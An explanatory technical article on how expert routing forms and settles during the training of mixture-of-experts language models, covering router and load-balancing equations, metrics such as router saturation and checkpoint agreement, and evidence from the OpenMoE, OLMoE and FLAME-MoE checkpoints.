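# How expert routing forms and settles while mixture-of-experts language models train

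## How a mixture-of-experts layer routes tokens and how it is trained

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that uses only part of its weights on any given piece of text. Most of the weights are in many small parallel networks called experts, and a learned component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The idea dates to the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) applied it to language models with up to thousands of experts in a layer, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such designs as recently dominant. When a model starts from random weights, the router's first choices are arbitrary. By the end of training, particular experts reliably receive particular kinds of text. Much of this assignment forms early, while the experts keep changing.

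### The layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts its weights so that it predicts missing or upcoming tokens better. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer a list of numbers, the hidden state $x$, stands for each token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes in information from other tokens in the passage. The second, the feed-forward layer, acts on each token separately. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

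$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x)$$

The model then adds the result back to $x$. Recent models use a gated variant with a third matrix, which serves the same purpose.

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through all of $W_1$ and $W_2$. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this one feed-forward network with $N$ of them, $E_1, \dots, E_N$, usually smaller and each with its own weights, and adds a router. Attention is unchanged. This design is attractive because the model can hold many more weights while the computation per token stays about the same.

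The router is normally a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$z = Wx, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $\mathcal{T}$; it is the token's routing assignment at this layer. The output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight $p_i$:

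$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, use exactly this form.

A toy layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and hidden states of two numbers. One token has the hidden state $x = (2, 1)$.

| Expert | Row of $W$ | Score $z_i$ | Probability $p_i$ | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | no |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | yes |
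| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | yes |

Only experts 2 and 4 run. If expert 2 outputs (1, −1) and expert 4 outputs (2, 0), then $y = 0.644 \times (1, -1) + 0.237 \times (2, 0)$, or about (1.12, −0.64), and the hidden state that leaves the layer is $x + y$, about (3.12, 0.36).

The two gate weights sum to 0.88 here, not 1, because the softmax ran over all four experts. Shazeer and colleagues selected the experts first and applied the softmax only to those, which would give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Both conventions are in use. The default OLMoE settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* do not rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to 1.

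The selection step provides almost no gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), because a tiny change to a score almost always leaves the chosen set unchanged. The router learns through the gate weights instead. If a larger contribution from expert 2 would have improved the prediction, training raises $p_2$ by shifting row 2 of $W$ toward $x$. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that the gradient on a router row is always a multiple of the hidden state. This update therefore also raises expert 2's score for similar tokens. The weights inside experts 1 and 3 get no update from this token because those experts never ran.

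In $z = Wx$, the hidden state $x$ depends on every layer below the router, and those layers are also training. A token's assignment can therefore change even if the router's weights $W$ stay fixed.

### Why routing collapses, and how training prevents it

Nothing in these equations makes the router spread tokens evenly over the experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to end up choosing the same few experts every time, and they explained this as a feedback loop. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on trains faster and becomes better, so the router gives it larger weights and sends it still more tokens.

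Muennighoff and colleagues observed this feedback loop when they trained a model without load balancing. In the first layer, the router initially sent all tokens to a single expert. A second expert eventually received some of them, while the rest stayed almost unused but still took up memory. An otherwise identical run with load balancing reached lower training and validation loss within a few billion tokens.

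Uneven load also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the popular experts become bottlenecks. Some implementations cap the number of tokens an expert may take from each batch, the group of training examples behind one weight update. In *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), a token sent to a full expert skips the layer. In such a model, the expert the router ranks highest for a token does not always process it.

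The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that training minimizes along with the prediction error. Shazeer and colleagues used two such terms plus random noise in the scores; later work, including that of Fedus and colleagues, simplified them to one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the batch's token assignments that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average of the probability $p_i$ over the batch. With four experts and even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the loss is 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 4. The shares $f_i$ are computed from counts and have no gradient, so the loss affects the router only through $P_i$. It pushes each $P_i$ down in proportion to $f_i$. The factor $N$ keeps the loss for even routing at 1 for any number of experts.

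A small coefficient sets the strength of this term. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective. Others are less sure that it is harmless. The balancing gradient reaches every row of the router on every token, including the rows of experts that had no part in processing it, and it can pull against the prediction objective. (Whether it also makes experts less specialized is a separate dispute.)

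Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed dropping the extra loss altogether. In their method, bias-based balancing, each expert has an offset $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer adds the offsets to the scores when it selects the top $k$, and leaves them out of the gate weights. After each batch it counts the tokens $c_i$ that went to each expert, compares them with the average $\bar{c}$, and moves every offset by a small fixed step $u$:

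$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

In the toy layer, suppose expert 4 has been overloaded and expert 1 idle for so long that their offsets are −0.6 and +0.6. The adjusted scores become 0.6, 2, −1 and 0.4, so the same token now goes to experts 2 and 1. Expert 1's output still keeps its original weight of 0.087. The counts come from past batches because counts from the current passage would leak information about later tokens into the processing of earlier ones.

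Wang and colleagues compared the load-balancing loss with the offsets on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert carried 72% more than an even share under the loss and 4% more under the offsets, averaged over layers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.56 with the loss and 9.50 with the offsets. Muennighoff and colleagues' unbalanced run showed that balancing with a loss works better than not balancing, and these results suggest that the offsets may work slightly better still.

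The offsets can also change which experts a token goes to, so they matter when judging whether routing has settled. The update rule keeps raising or lowering them as long as any imbalance remains. If a token's second and third scores are close, these changes can switch its experts even when the router matrix and the hidden state stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that with a step of 0.01, ten times the size they recommend, the offsets fluctuated enough late in training to worsen the balance.

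The router z-loss often appears beside the load-balancing loss but has a different purpose. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, introduced it to stop training runs from diverging. For a batch of $B$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RZ}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{t=1}^{B} \left( \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{t,j}} \right)^2$$

where $z_{t,j}$ is the score of expert $j$ for token $t$. It penalizes large scores. The toy token contributes about 5.95; doubling all four of its scores would raise that to about 17.2, although the ranking of the experts would stay the same.

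Large scores are a problem because computers store large numbers less precisely, and the exponential in the softmax magnifies the rounding errors. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. In a common low-precision format, the 128.5 can round to 128, which lowers the leading expert's probability from 0.142 to 0.091. In their tests, all three runs with the z-loss were stable, compared with four of six baseline runs, and prediction quality did not get worse. Three runs is a small sample, but Muennighoff and colleagues later found that the z-loss reduced loss spikes and improved results in their setup, though it slowed training by about 2%.

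### Checkpoints and OLMoE

A finished model shows only its final routing. To see how that routing developed, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights saved at intervals during training. They can run the same text through each checkpoint and compare which experts each token goes to.

Few developers release the checkpoints, data and code needed to study how routing changes during training. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *OLMoE*, surveyed 14 mixture-of-experts models with public weights. Twelve came with a single checkpoint, OpenMoE with 6 and OLMoE with 244. Only OpenMoE and OLMoE had fully open data and code. Without the training data, outsiders cannot check whether a test passage was in the training set, or resume training partway through with one thing changed.

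Much of what outsiders know about how routing changes during training comes from one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI built with the company Contextual AI and released in September 2024. It has 16 layers, each with 64 experts, of which 8 process each token. That allows about 4.4 billion sets of experts per layer. The model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. The experts account for roughly 6.4 billion parameters, based on the model's published dimensions, and all 16 routers together account for about 2 million, or 0.03% of the model.

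The developers trained the model from scratch on 5.1 trillion tokens and published a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, or roughly every 20 billion tokens. They used the load-balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.01 and the z-loss with a coefficient of 0.001, with no offsets and no cap on the number of tokens an expert may take. This setup makes the routing records fairly easy to interpret. However, the model is small by current standards and comes from a single training run with one balancing recipe, so a pattern in its checkpoints could be particular to it.

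Jha and colleagues trained their own models, with between 80 million and 1 billion active parameters, and found that routing stabilized early in all of them. This gives some reason to think that early settling is not specific to one model. "Early" still needs a definition and a number, which may differ between layers. It is also unclear whether the assignments are fixed by the training data, the balancing rule, the random starting weights, or the same feedback between router and expert that drives collapse. A stable assignment determines only which tokens reach an expert. The expert's weights, the gate weights on its output, and the hidden states coming in can all keep changing, and routing records alone cannot show how much.

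## Measuring whether routing has settled

All measures of whether routing has settled start from a record of the experts chosen for each token at each layer and checkpoint. A token here is one occurrence in one passage, so "bank" in two sentences counts as two tokens, which may go to different experts. At a given layer, $\mathcal{T}_t(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts that checkpoint $t$ chooses for token $x$, and $e_t(x)$ is the one with the highest score. The measures differ mainly in which checkpoints they compare.

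### Router saturation

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced router saturation, which compares each checkpoint with the last one. Over $M$ tokens it is

$$S_k(t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \frac{|\mathcal{T}_t(x) \cap \mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{end}}(x)|}{k}$$

Suppose a layer has 64 experts, uses 8 per token, and has a saturation of 60%. Then a token shares on average 4.8 of its 8 experts with the final model. This average does not show that 60% of tokens share all eight, although Muennighoff and colleagues invite that reading when they describe a value of about 60% by saying that the model "already uses the same 8 experts". If 80% of tokens share five experts with the final model and 20% share four, saturation is 60% and no token shares all eight. If each expert in a set had an independent 60% chance of being in the final set, about 1.7% of tokens would share all eight. The figure could be as high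 as 60%, but only if the remaining tokens shared no experts.

Some of the overlap is luck. If a checkpoint picked its 8 experts at random from 64, each of the final model's 8 would have an 8/64 chance of being among them, so saturation would read 12.5%. For $k = 1$ the chance level is 1/64, or 1.6%. A standard correction rescales the score so that chance level $b$ becomes 0 and full agreement stays at 1:

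$$S' = \frac{S - b}{1 - b}$$

The 60% reading becomes $(0.60 - 0.125)/0.875$, or about 54%. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) applies this formula to a purity score in a study of expert routing and calculates $b$ from the group sizes in the data instead of assuming equal groups.

That detail matters for saturation too, because $b = k/N$ is right only when the layer uses its experts evenly. If $u_i(t)$ is the share of tokens whose chosen set includes expert $i$, the overlap to expect from load alone is

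$$b = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(t)\, u_i(\mathrm{end})$$

If the same 32 of the 64 experts handle all the tokens at both checkpoints and share them evenly, $b$ is 25% and the measured saturation of 60% corrects to 47%. If a layer collapses fully and sends every token to the same eight experts, saturation and $b$ are both 100% from then on. Load therefore has to be checked before high saturation can count as evidence about how the router treats different tokens.

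Measured saturation also depends on $k$. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which presents a family of small open models with checkpoints, reports saturation at $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a model that trained with $k = 8$. With 64 experts, the chance levels are 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.3% and 12.5%. Saturation also ignores the order of experts within the top $k$, so a token that keeps all eight experts but swaps the top two scores 100% at $k = 8$ and 0% at $k = 1$.

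### Agreement between neighboring checkpoints

Saturation needs a finished run to compare against. Jha and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one before it and counted the tokens that kept their top expert:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[ e_t(x) = e_{t-1}(x) \right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two experts are the same and 0 otherwise. They used 16,384 tokens of held-out web text and averaged the result over layers. With 64 experts, chance agreement is again about 1/64. For a reading near 95%, the sampling error would be only about 0.2 percentage points if the tokens were independent. It is somewhat larger in practice because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

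Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, used a version for whole sets, the router change rate. It is the average share of a token's $k$ experts that were absent from its set at the previous checkpoint:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \frac{|\mathcal{T}_{t}(x) \setminus \mathcal{T}_{t-1}(x)|}{k}$$

One minus this rate is the set version of adjacent-checkpoint stability.

A high value of either version does not by itself show that routing has settled, because small changes between checkpoints can add up. Suppose 95% of tokens keep their top expert from each checkpoint to the next. If every token is equally likely to move at each interval, regardless of its earlier moves, and no token returns to an expert it left, then about 60% of tokens ($0.95^{10}$) still have their original expert after ten intervals, and about 8% do after fifty.

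A layer that is not drifting can also produce the same 95%. Suppose 90% of tokens never change experts, while the other 10% are nearly tied between two experts and go to either with equal probability at each checkpoint. Half of these nearly tied tokens have the same expert at consecutive checkpoints, so stability is 95%, and it is still 95% between checkpoints ten or a hundred intervals apart. Without assumptions about which tokens move, 95% stability between consecutive checkpoints guarantees only that at least half of the tokens have the same expert ten intervals later.

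Distinguishing these cases requires comparing checkpoints from widely separated points in training. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) compares every pair of saved checkpoints in models trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens. With ordinary top-k routing, nearby checkpoints agreed closely but distant ones agreed less, so at least some of the small changes added up in that setup. The top-k model used bias-based balancing, and an exploratory plot shows the selection threshold of one expert in an early layer drifting upward throughout training, which may partly explain the weaker agreement.

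The agreement score in that paper is the Jaccard index, the number of assignments shared by both checkpoints divided by the number that appear at either. It suits the paper's routing method, which varies the number of experts per token. When $k$ is fixed, the index pooled over all tokens equals $S/(2 - S)$, so an overlap of 60% becomes 43%. Equally stable routing can therefore look much less stable when reported as a Jaccard index than as a saturation value.

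### The last fluctuation step

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *StableMoE*, followed individual tokens in models that use one expert per token. They defined a token's last fluctuation step as the last step at which its expert differs from its final one:

$$\ell(x) = \max \{\, t : e_t(x) \neq e_{\mathrm{end}}(x) \,\}$$

Researchers can track how routing settles by plotting, at each training step, the share of tokens that have already changed experts for the last time. Dai and colleagues plotted this for BASE Layer, an earlier design, and found that a sizeable minority of tokens were still changing experts late in training.

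A small invented example shows how the measures differ. Four tokens pass through six checkpoints, and each cell gives the token's top expert.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Token B | 7 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Token C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Token D | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Saturation ($k = 1$) | 25% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
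| Adjacent stability | – | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Settled for good | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

At checkpoint 2, three tokens have their final expert but only two have settled, because token B later goes back to expert 7. Its last fluctuation comes at checkpoint 4. The settled share cannot exceed top-1 saturation, because every settled token already has the same top-1 expert as in the final model. Token D reaches its final expert only at the end, yet it lowers adjacent stability at just two checkpoints.

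The last fluctuation step is the strictest of these measures and perhaps the most fragile. One late flip between two nearly tied experts makes a token's routing appear to settle late, even if it had been stable for a long time before. Widely spaced checkpoints can make routing appear to settle too early, because they miss a token that switches experts and switches back between two saves. The *FLAME-MoE* runs, for instance, have only ten checkpoints each.

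### Other reasons the numbers rise

Saturation must reach 100% at the end, because the final checkpoint agrees with itself, and it climbs toward that value even if the router never settles. If routing drifted steadily, keeping 95% of top-1 assignments in each interval, top-1 saturation would be about 60% ten intervals before the end, 77% five intervals before and 95% one interval before. So a rising curve is not evidence of settling. High saturation long before the end is better evidence, especially if distant pairs of checkpoints also agree closely. Routing lock-in, in which later training barely changes assignments, implies both. The reference point is also somewhat arbitrary, because the same checkpoint would have received a different score if the developers had stopped the run earlier.

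Adjacent stability also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Muennighoff and colleagues reduced it to zero over the last 100 billion tokens of OLMoE's training. In *FLAME-MoE* it falls over the last 10% of steps, which is the interval between the last two of ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Neighboring checkpoints then agree more because the weights hardly change, even if the router would have kept changing assignments at the earlier rate. Comparing checkpoints from a period of constant learning rate avoids this problem.

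The spacing between checkpoints matters just as much. Jha and colleagues saved most of their checkpoints 200 steps apart, and they warn that their runs with 1,000-step spacing are not directly comparable. Under the independent-change assumption, 95% stability over 200 steps corresponds to 77% over 1,000. OLMoE's released checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so a stability figure computed from them would not be directly comparable with either.

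Saturation and adjacent stability can also lead to different conclusions about the same layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first layer of their models saturated much more slowly than the others, although its change rate was only modestly different. They concluded that the first layer routes stably despite its slow saturation. But accumulating drift would produce the same results. If two layers change at similar rates and one stays further from its final routing, that layer's changes are probably adding up while more of the other layer's changes reverse.

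None of these measures uses the gate weights. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that these weights can still change at 100% saturation. In the toy layer of the previous section, the router chose experts 2 and 4, and the layer's output was about (1.12, −0.64). Suppose later training moves the four probabilities from (0.087, 0.644, 0.032, 0.237) to (0.12, 0.40, 0.10, 0.38). The router still chooses experts 2 and 4, so saturation does not change. If the experts themselves have not changed, the output is now (1.16, −0.40). The total variation distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, reflects this change with a value of 0.24. *Expert Threshold Routing* also reports a total variation distance, but it first gives every chosen expert equal weight, so it measures only changes in which experts are chosen.

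### Stable assignment is not specialization

Specialization has to be measured separately from routing stability. If a layer assigned each token occurrence to experts at random once and kept those assignments, its routing would be perfectly stable, but no expert would receive a distinctive kind of text. Conversely, all the legal text could move from expert 5 to expert 9 between two checkpoints, with strong specialization at both. Jha and colleagues add that experts with entirely separate sets of tokens may still learn similar functions, so specialization needs some measures of what an expert receives and others of what it does.

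Two of the simplest measures come from Muennighoff and colleagues. Domain share is the fraction of a domain's tokens that have a given expert among their $k$, where a domain is a source of text such as scientific papers or computer code:

$$\mathrm{DomainShare}(i, D) = \frac{N_{i,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{i,D}$ is how many of them go to expert $i$. If each token goes to 8 of 64 experts and the experts are used evenly, each expert's share is 12.5%. The measure describes where a domain's tokens go, but not which domains make up most of an expert's input. An expert with a 100% share of scientific papers could also receive every token of computer code.

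Vocabulary share is the same fraction computed for one vocabulary entry, such as "Sunday", instead of for a domain. Muennighoff and colleagues compute it separately for the token the model is reading and for the token that comes next. Rare entries distort it because a word that appears only once in the sample automatically gives some expert a 100% share at $k = 1$. The researchers therefore left entries with fewer than ten appearances out of their list of examples.

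*FLAME-MoE* tracks vocabulary share by picking the two entries with the highest share for each expert at the end of training, then looking up their shares at earlier checkpoints. It finds a steady rise. Some rise is expected from this selection effect alone, because entries chosen for being extreme at one checkpoint tend to be less extreme at others. Choosing the entries at a middle checkpoint and following their shares in both directions would show how much of the rise is real.

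Mutual information condenses the domain shares of a whole layer into one number. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, computed it as

$$I = H\big(p(e)\big) - \sum_{d} p(d)\, H\big(p(e \mid d)\big)$$

where $p(e)$ is the distribution of assignments over experts, $p(e \mid d)$ is the same distribution within domain $d$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The result is zero when all domains use the experts in the same proportions. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the domains themselves, only when knowing the expert is enough to name the domain. With the seven equally sampled domains in their test, the maximum is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95.

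Mutual information between domain and expert can be low even when the domain shares show an obvious preference. Suppose there are two equally common domains and four experts, with one expert per token. One domain sends 80% of its tokens to experts 1 and 2, split evenly, and 20% to experts 3 and 4, also split evenly; the other does the opposite. The mutual information is 0.19, only 28% of the maximum of $\ln 2$. For the released OLMoE model, Hou and Yurtsever measured about 7% of the maximum. They counted each of a token's eight expert assignments separately, so their figure misses any information in the combination.

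They also shuffled the domain labels among the passages, and the score fell to 0.0007, which shows how much could arise by chance. Because a collapsed router would also score low, they confirmed that the experts were used nearly equally overall.

For what an expert does, Jha and colleagues measured the knockout cost. They set one expert's output to zero, left everything else alone, and recorded how much the prediction loss $L$ on held-out text increased:

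$$\Delta_i = L(\text{expert } i \text{ zeroed}) - L$$

A large drop in performance after zeroing an expert is reasonable evidence of specialization, because removing a redundant expert should do little harm. But the drop also depends on how many tokens the expert handles. When every training token was unique, zeroing an expert hurt models with fewer experts more, as one would expect if each expert handles more of the text. Zeroing also doesn't send the expert's tokens to a replacement, so another expert that computes nearly the same function can't compensate unless the router had already chosen it for those tokens. Sending the tokens to the next-ranked expert instead would test more directly whether another expert can do the same job.

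## Routing in the released checkpoints of OpenMoE, OLMoE and FLAME-MoE

Researchers have tracked routing through the released checkpoints of three families of open models. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) came first, followed by *OLMoE* (Muennighoff and colleagues) and then *FLAME-MoE*, which added seven models of different sizes. All three report that routing takes shape early, but "early" covers very different amounts of training, because the runs differ in length by a factor of more than 200 and their first checkpoints come at different stages. The table describes the model in each family that supplies most of the evidence.

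| | OpenMoE-8B/32E | OLMoE-1B-7B | FLAME-MoE-1.7B-10.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 5.1 trillion | 23.1 billion |
| Layers with a router | 4 of 24 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 18 |
| Experts per routed layer | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Experts the router chooses per token | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Extra networks that process every token | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| End of warm-up, in tokens | about 20 billion | about 10 billion | about 0.2 billion |
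| First checkpoint, in tokens | about 200 billion | 21 billion | 2.3 billion |
| First checkpoint, as share of the run | 18% | 0.4% | 10% |

Warm-up is the first phase of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. In all three runs, it ended well before the first checkpoint.

### Token identity in OpenMoE

Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE spread text from different domains, such as books, Wikipedia and code, almost evenly over its experts. It did the same with programming languages as different as Assembly and Python. Natural languages separated more clearly. For example, simplified and traditional Chinese both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both went disproportionately to expert 14.

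The strongest routing pattern was by individual vocabulary entry. The fragment "ed" ends many unrelated words, and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went to the same few experts whatever the context. The entries each expert receives most often also look like grammatical groups, such as "have", "has" and "had" for expert 30 and "can", "will" and "would" for expert 31. Expert 21 most often receives the equals sign and the line break, which would explain why mathematics and code are routed to it more often. The differences between languages may have the same cause, because the model's tokenizer mostly gives different languages different vocabulary entries. Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialization, and they saw it again in DeepSeek-MoE, which also started from random weights.

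The OpenMoE paper also compares intermediate checkpoints. For "ed" and for "an", it plots the share of tokens that went to each of the 32 experts, and the curves from different checkpoints overlap almost completely. This overlap is impressive because the training changed a great deal. After 780 billion tokens, the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to about 15% (another passage of the paper gives 20%). They also switched the objective to ordinary next-token prediction; until then, the model had been trained to fill in masked spans and to complete passages from a given opening. Its accuracy on the training task dropped sharply at the switch, but the expert preferences of the two fragments hardly moved.

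Still, the evidence covers only two of the 256,000 vocabulary entries. By default, the plots show just the third of the four routed layers, because Xue and colleagues saw no significant differences between layers. Both entries are also very common, and the routing of common entries could plausibly settle first.

The plots also show how an entry's occurrences are distributed among experts overall, but not whether each occurrence keeps its expert. This hardly matters for an entry whose occurrences mostly use one expert. If 90% of the "ed" tokens use a given expert at each of two checkpoints, at least 80% use it at both. But if an entry's occurrences split evenly between two experts, the plots could be identical even if every occurrence had switched experts.

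Xue and colleagues suggest that the model probably learned its routing around the warm-up stage, but they had no checkpoint from that stage. They explain in an appendix that they had not expected routing to settle so early, and that limited storage let them keep a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens. Warm-up lasted 10,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, so the first checkpoint comes roughly ten times as far into training. The claim about warm-up is therefore an extrapolation from plots that show stable preferences for two entries from 200 billion tokens onward.

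OpenMoE caps the number of tokens each expert may take. On multilingual and instruction-following text, the experts chosen for a large share of the tokens late in a passage were already full, so those tokens passed only through the one network that processes every token. Xue and colleagues attribute this to routing that became fixed early in pretraining. However, a router that kept adapting to the pretraining data until the last step could be just as unbalanced on unfamiliar text. The overflow shows that the balance between experts depends on the data, but it probably isn't evidence of when the routing settled.

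*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the OpenMoE checkpoints and 34 from OLMoE, mainly to follow individual neurons, which keep changing. For comparison, it also ranked the experts in each layer by how much they contributed to the layer's output on text from a given domain. The median rank correlation between neighboring checkpoints was 0.99 for OLMoE and 0.92 for OpenMoE. The checkpoints are on average 150 to 200 billion tokens apart for both models, so spacing is unlikely to explain the difference in correlation. OpenMoE's experts may therefore have shifted more than the plots for "ed" and "an" suggest. This evidence is indirect, though, because an expert's contribution depends on its gate weights and internal weights as well as on which tokens it receives.

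### Saturation in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how early routing settles in OLMoE. They ran a random 0.5% of the validation data from C4, a corpus of web pages, through four checkpoints, which they label as 1%, 10%, 20% and 40% of pretraining. At each one they computed router saturation against the final pretraining checkpoint. With all eight chosen experts counted, the most saturated layers reached about 60% at the 1% checkpoint and about 80% at the 40% checkpoint, while other layers were lower.

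The "1%" label appears to be wrong. Each training step processed 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in total, so the full run of 5.133 trillion tokens took about 1.22 million steps. The paper places the first checkpoint at 5,000 steps and 20 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of the run. A true 1% would be about 12,200 steps and 51 billion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists 41 billion tokens in the name of OLMoE's step-10,000 checkpoint, which fits the same conversion. Since the step and token counts agree, the error is more likely in the percentage. The correction strengthens the result, because the best layers reached 60% in less than half the training that the label implies.

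After correcting for chance, assuming even load, the two readings are 54% and 77%. The best layers therefore went more than half the way from random agreement to their final routing within the first 0.4% of training, and gained another 23 percentage points over the next 40%.

Part of the 23-point rise comes from the later checkpoint being closer to the end of training, as with any saturation curve, so the rise need not mean that the router was still converging. At the 40% mark, with 3.1 trillion tokens left, corrected agreement with the final checkpoint was 77%. If agreement decays at a constant rate per token, it should be about 65% for the first checkpoint, which had 5.1 trillion tokens left. The measured value is 54%. This estimate is rough because the published values are rounded and the best layer may differ between checkpoints, but it suggests that assignments changed slowly after the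 first checkpoint, and only somewhat faster at first than later.

Whether this counts as lock-in depends on how strictly the term is defined. At 40% of pretraining, a token in one of the layers with the highest agreement shared on average 6.4 of its eight experts with the final model. The other 1.6 would still be replaced, which is a larger change than "barely alters" suggests. But a very large amount of training remained, and if the published schedule covered the whole run, the learning rate was still about 70% of its peak, so small weight updates cannot be the main reason for the agreement.

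Later layers reached high saturation sooner than earlier ones. This may seem surprising, because a late router's input depends on every layer below it, and those layers are still training. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, at the end of training, experts in later layers also concentrated more on particular vocabulary entries. In those layers, routing also depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the token it is reading.

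In OpenMoE, routing seemed to follow the current token in much the same way at every depth. In OLMoE, routing in later layers follows the model's predictions more closely than in earlier layers, and it also settles sooner. Early settling would be easy to explain if routing depended only on the current token's identity, which never changes during training. It is harder to explain when routing follows predictions, because they depend on context.

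Layer 0, the first layer, saturates much more slowly than the rest. This too is the opposite of what we would expect if routing depended on token identity. The first router receives little besides the current token's embedding and the result of one round of attention, so a rule based on identity should be easiest to establish there. An expert in this layer can still specialize, even though the layer's routing takes a long time to settle. By the end of training, one of its experts is among the eight chosen for nearly every token of scientific text from the arXiv domain.

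Muennighoff and colleagues connect the first layer's slow settling to a design choice in DeepSeekMoE, which kept an ordinary feed-forward network in that layer because load balancing converged slowly there. They reason that if assignments in the first layer keep changing, an expert may suddenly receive far more tokens than before, which would disturb the balance. This could explain why slow settling makes balancing harder, but not why the first layer settles slowly, a question they leave to future work. The pattern is probably not an accident of one run, since Nguyen and colleagues found a slow first layer in their own models. OpenMoE and FLAME-MoE cannot be used to check this, because OpenMoE has a router only in every sixth layer and FLAME-MoE has none in its first.

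### Saturation in FLAME-MoE

A group at Carnegie Mellon University trained the largest FLAME-MoE model for 11,029 steps and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps. By the midpoint most layers had passed 70%, and deeper layers generally reached that level sooner, as in OLMoE. The learning rate did not start to fall until the last tenth of the run, so its decay cannot explain the early rise.

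FLAME-MoE's 70% agreement at its midpoint is hardly comparable to OLMoE's 80% at the 40% mark, even though the values look close. FLAME-MoE had fewer than 12 billion tokens left to train on, while OLMoE had trillions, over 250 times as many. OLMoE's figure is therefore much stronger evidence of settled routing.

The reference point differs just as much. FLAME-MoE's entire run covered only slightly more tokens than OLMoE's did before its first checkpoint, though it made about twice as many weight updates because each batch was half the size. At that checkpoint, about 40% of assignments still differed from the final routing even in OLMoE's most settled layers. If FLAME-MoE had trained for trillions of tokens, its routing might well have kept changing too. Its saturation values therefore measure agreement with a router that had probably not settled.

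FLAME-MoE's results complement OLMoE's because they cover roughly the period that OLMoE's checkpoints miss. Most of FLAME-MoE's rise in that period came in the first several billion tokens. FLAME-MoE is a different model with a different batch size, so this is only weak evidence about OLMoE.

*FLAME-MoE* also reports that larger models saturate more slowly, particularly in their early layers. In the largest model, the first layer with a router started at a notably lower top-1 saturation than in the smaller ones. The developers interpret this as larger models having more room to refine their routing. The difference could also come from run length, because the developers scaled the training data to model size, from 4.4 billion tokens for the smallest model to 23.1 billion for the largest. At 10% of its run, the largest model had about five times as many weight updates left as the smallest,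 so its routing had more opportunity to drift from its assignments at that point. The number of layers also varied, from 9 to 18. Training models of several sizes on the same number of tokens would separate these effects.

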